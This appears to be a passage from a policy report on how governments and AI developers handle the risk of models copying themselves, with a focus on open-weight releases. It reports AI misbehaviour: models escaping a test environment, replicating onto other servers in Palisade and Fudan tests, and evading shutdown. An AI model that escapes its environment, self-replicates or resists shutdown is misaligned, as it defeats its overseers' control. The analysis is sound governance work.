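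The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule and stop enforcing it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not completed the rescission, so the rule legally remained in place but had no practical effect. The rule had never covered open-weight developers, so ending it did not affect them.

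The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models and left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer". It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate leading models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This kept part of NTIA's monitoring idea, but the plan set no thresholds for restricting a release and did not mention self-replication.

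### Interventions in 2026

By mid-2026 the administration was intervening directly in releases. According to SAN, a federal directive forced Anthropic to disable access to its two most advanced models because foreign nationals might use them. A few weeks later, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with the government approving customers one by one.

The legal basis for such measures was unclear. In Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked what standards and legal authority the administration would use to restrict a model's development, release or continued deployment under Executive Order 14409. A Japanese article, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), reported in August that the US safety review did not cover open-weight models. It called this boundary strange, and from the standpoint of self-replication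 it is, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release. But officials who approve customers one by one could not do the same for a public download, so they would have to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model before it was published.

The administration did consider restricting open-weight models from China. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, describes a renewed push after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. The stated concern was cybersecurity, but Uko warns that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national-security grounds, and that even Kimi K3 was far behind the leading Western models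 on cybersecurity tests.

Companies on both sides also had commercial interests at stake. Many technology companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and most of them had business interests in such models. OpenAI signed it, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on their cheaper Chinese competitors.

The measures the government took were narrower. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department was mainly concerned about the transfer of sensitive data to China. dpa-AFX's *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the order took effect at the end of July, became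 public in October and excluded Defense Department systems. The order limits what agencies may use but does not prevent DeepSeek from publishing weights.

Officials also discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the aim was to discourage dependence on these models without imposing new restrictions. None of these reports gives self-replication as a reason.

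In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government no power to stop a release.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have been more willing than the White House to name loss of control as a danger. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to federal testing before deployment. The tests would look for several dangers, including loss of control and "scheming behavior". The bill defines deployment to include open-source releases, so it could delay the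 publication of weights.

A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan relies more on disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight", provided the harm is large enough. A self-replicating agent could meet that definition, but the main duties would not apply to a small laboratory that published the agent's model.

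Another bill would let a judge halt the release or use of a model at the Commerce Department's request. The Iranian agency Mehr News, relaying Reuters and Politico, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. It would also have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model circumventing its developer's controls. The last of these is close to loss of control, but it applies poorly to open-weight models, because the developer has few controls left to circumvent once a model is on someone else's machine.

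Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Possible triggers include loss of control and attempts to evade shutdown orders (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

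No developer can keep that ability over copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. Applying the duty to every copy would in effect forbid open-weight releases of the covered models, while applying it only to copies the developer runs would miss the replicas that are hardest to remove.

Congress had not settled on an approach by the end of the year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. The reported changes concern incident reports, state laws and AI systems that help build new models.

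### California's shutdown dispute and the laws that followed

A bill before California's legislature in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics objected that developers could not do this for published weights. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", but critics kept objecting. In August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared someone might delete it.

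The amendment was sensible for open developers, but it did not cover the copies that a self-replicating model would make on other people's servers. Another part of the bill would still have applied to open weights, by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". One such harm was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight and in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Breaking into servers is a crime, so an outbreak could have qualified if it did enough damage.

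Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was a good criticism with regard to self-replication, because small models can run on more machines.

California's next law, SB 53, kept a large compute threshold and dropped the ban on dangerous releases. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version largely follows SB 53.

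| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Loss of control | A model committing serious crimes with limited human oversight | A model evading the control of its developer or user | Largely follows SB 53 |
| Main duties | Prevent unreasonable risks and be able to shut down models the developer controls | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
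| Could it stop an open release? | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | No | No |

SB 53 covers loss of control by a model's developer "or user", so it fits open weights better than a definition based on the developer's control alone. A person who runs a downloaded model can lose control of it, even though the developer never controlled that copy. The law counts such a loss of control as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

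The duty to report incidents is even narrower. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that copied itself to thousands of servers without injuring anyone might not qualify, although regulators would want to know about it early.

All three texts set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Qwen3.6-27B probably falls below even the EU threshold, so the state laws would not require its developer to consider whether the model could copy itself.

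Federal lawmakers may also override the states. Gold (2026), in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, reports that the administration asked Congress in March to pre-empt state laws on how developers build models. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have done so for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. That would have made it hard for a state to restrict the release of weights, because the developer decides whether to publish them before anyone uses the model. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one.

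### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 refers to self-replication more directly than the US state laws do. A national standards committee published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It describes a future in which AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. It also treats open-source release as a source of risk, because flaws in a published model can spread to products built on it and criminals can adapt the model.

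The framework is guidance and does not tell developers to withhold models that can replicate themselves. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some services before companies offer them to the public. These rules can delay a chatbot's launch, but they apply to services in China and deal largely with content, so they are poorly suited to stopping developers from publishing model weights worldwide.

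Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including those that replicated in the Fudan and Palisade tests. Official Chinese guidance treats self-replication as a serious future danger, but it does not specify a test result that should lead a laboratory to withhold a model's weights.

### Anthropic's trigger becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but its policy is an example of how a developer's view of self-replication can change. In September 2023, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy made "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against theft and misuse. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the clause. The policy defined those signs as a 50% success rate across a set of test tasks.

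Anthropic changed the test before it changed the trigger. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it replaced the tasks named in the first version with software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It concedes that, on one reading, the policy required a formal update first, but considers the new test stronger. It may well have been, though a two-hour programming task is a less direct sign of self-replication than an attempt to copy a model.

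In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". According to the text quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of those expert tasks, which "could be precursors to full autonomous replication" or to automated AI research. Anthropic explained that reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically bring the safeguards into force. This is defensible if the tasks are only precursors, since a model could do several hours of programming without being able to survive on its own.

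Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Air and colleagues report that it drops autonomous replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite were general. It wanted to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes reports that estimate risk across all its deployed models. It still has a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross by doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities.

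The change had little immediate effect on Anthropic's safeguards, since the company had already applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of weapons risks. But Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as version 3.0, and in Palisade's tests it was far better than any other model at installing a working copy of Qwen. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. That remaining threshold does not replace the old one, because a model can be very good at copying weights to new servers and still be some way from doubling the pace of AI progress.

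### OpenAI's research category and the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category, and the highest level included a model able to survive and replicate in the wild. Version 2 tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication became a "research category", which, as Air and colleagues note, no longer determines whether a model can be released.

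OpenAI says it tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Capabilities in its Research categories could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all these criteria. Later evidence has weakened the case for leaving autonomous replication off the tracked list. Palisade has shown how to measure a large part of it, and for a model with public weights the harm could be hard to reverse. It remains uncertain whether replicating agents would do more damage than ordinary malware, so OpenAI could still argue that the risk is not new or severe enough.

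The framework's definition of autonomous replication also excludes cases that depend on capabilities it tracks elsewhere, which avoids counting the same danger twice. An agent that spreads by hacking would therefore fall largely under cybersecurity. But a model reaches the "High" cyber level by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting serious flaws, so copying itself to a server with one deliberate weakness would not be enough.

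OpenAI applied this framework when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman had postponed the release for more safety tests, pointing out that the company could not take the weights back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the researchers then fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and to solve security contests.

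The fine-tuned model did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level in both areas. Zhang notes that on one test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed model, and the best models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, performed about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not greatly advance them. This was in effect a marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of it.

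This is a much better test for an open-weight release than one that leaves the refusals in place, and a developer could use the same method to test for self-replication. OpenAI's published results include no such test. The hacking contests cover some of the skills needed to break into a machine, but they do not test whether a model can move its weights there and start a working copy. The omission matters because both models are easy to run. The larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have.

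### What Meta's first framework covered

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, was written with open releases in mind and could prevent one. If a model gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an outcome, Meta would stop developing it. The outcomes all concerned cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, and did not include self-replication or loss of control.

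One of the cyber outcomes was an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-defended corporate network. A model capable of that would probably have most of the skills needed to replicate by hacking, so Meta might have held it back without testing for self-replication. Other developers' policies could have the same effect, since Zhang finds that nearly all published policies set triggers for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

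But a cyber trigger covers only part of the ability to self-replicate, since the strongest model in Palisade's tests stood out for installing the copy rather than for hacking. A developer that tests only for hacking could miss such an improvement and publish the weights of a model that is much better at spreading than its cyber score suggests.
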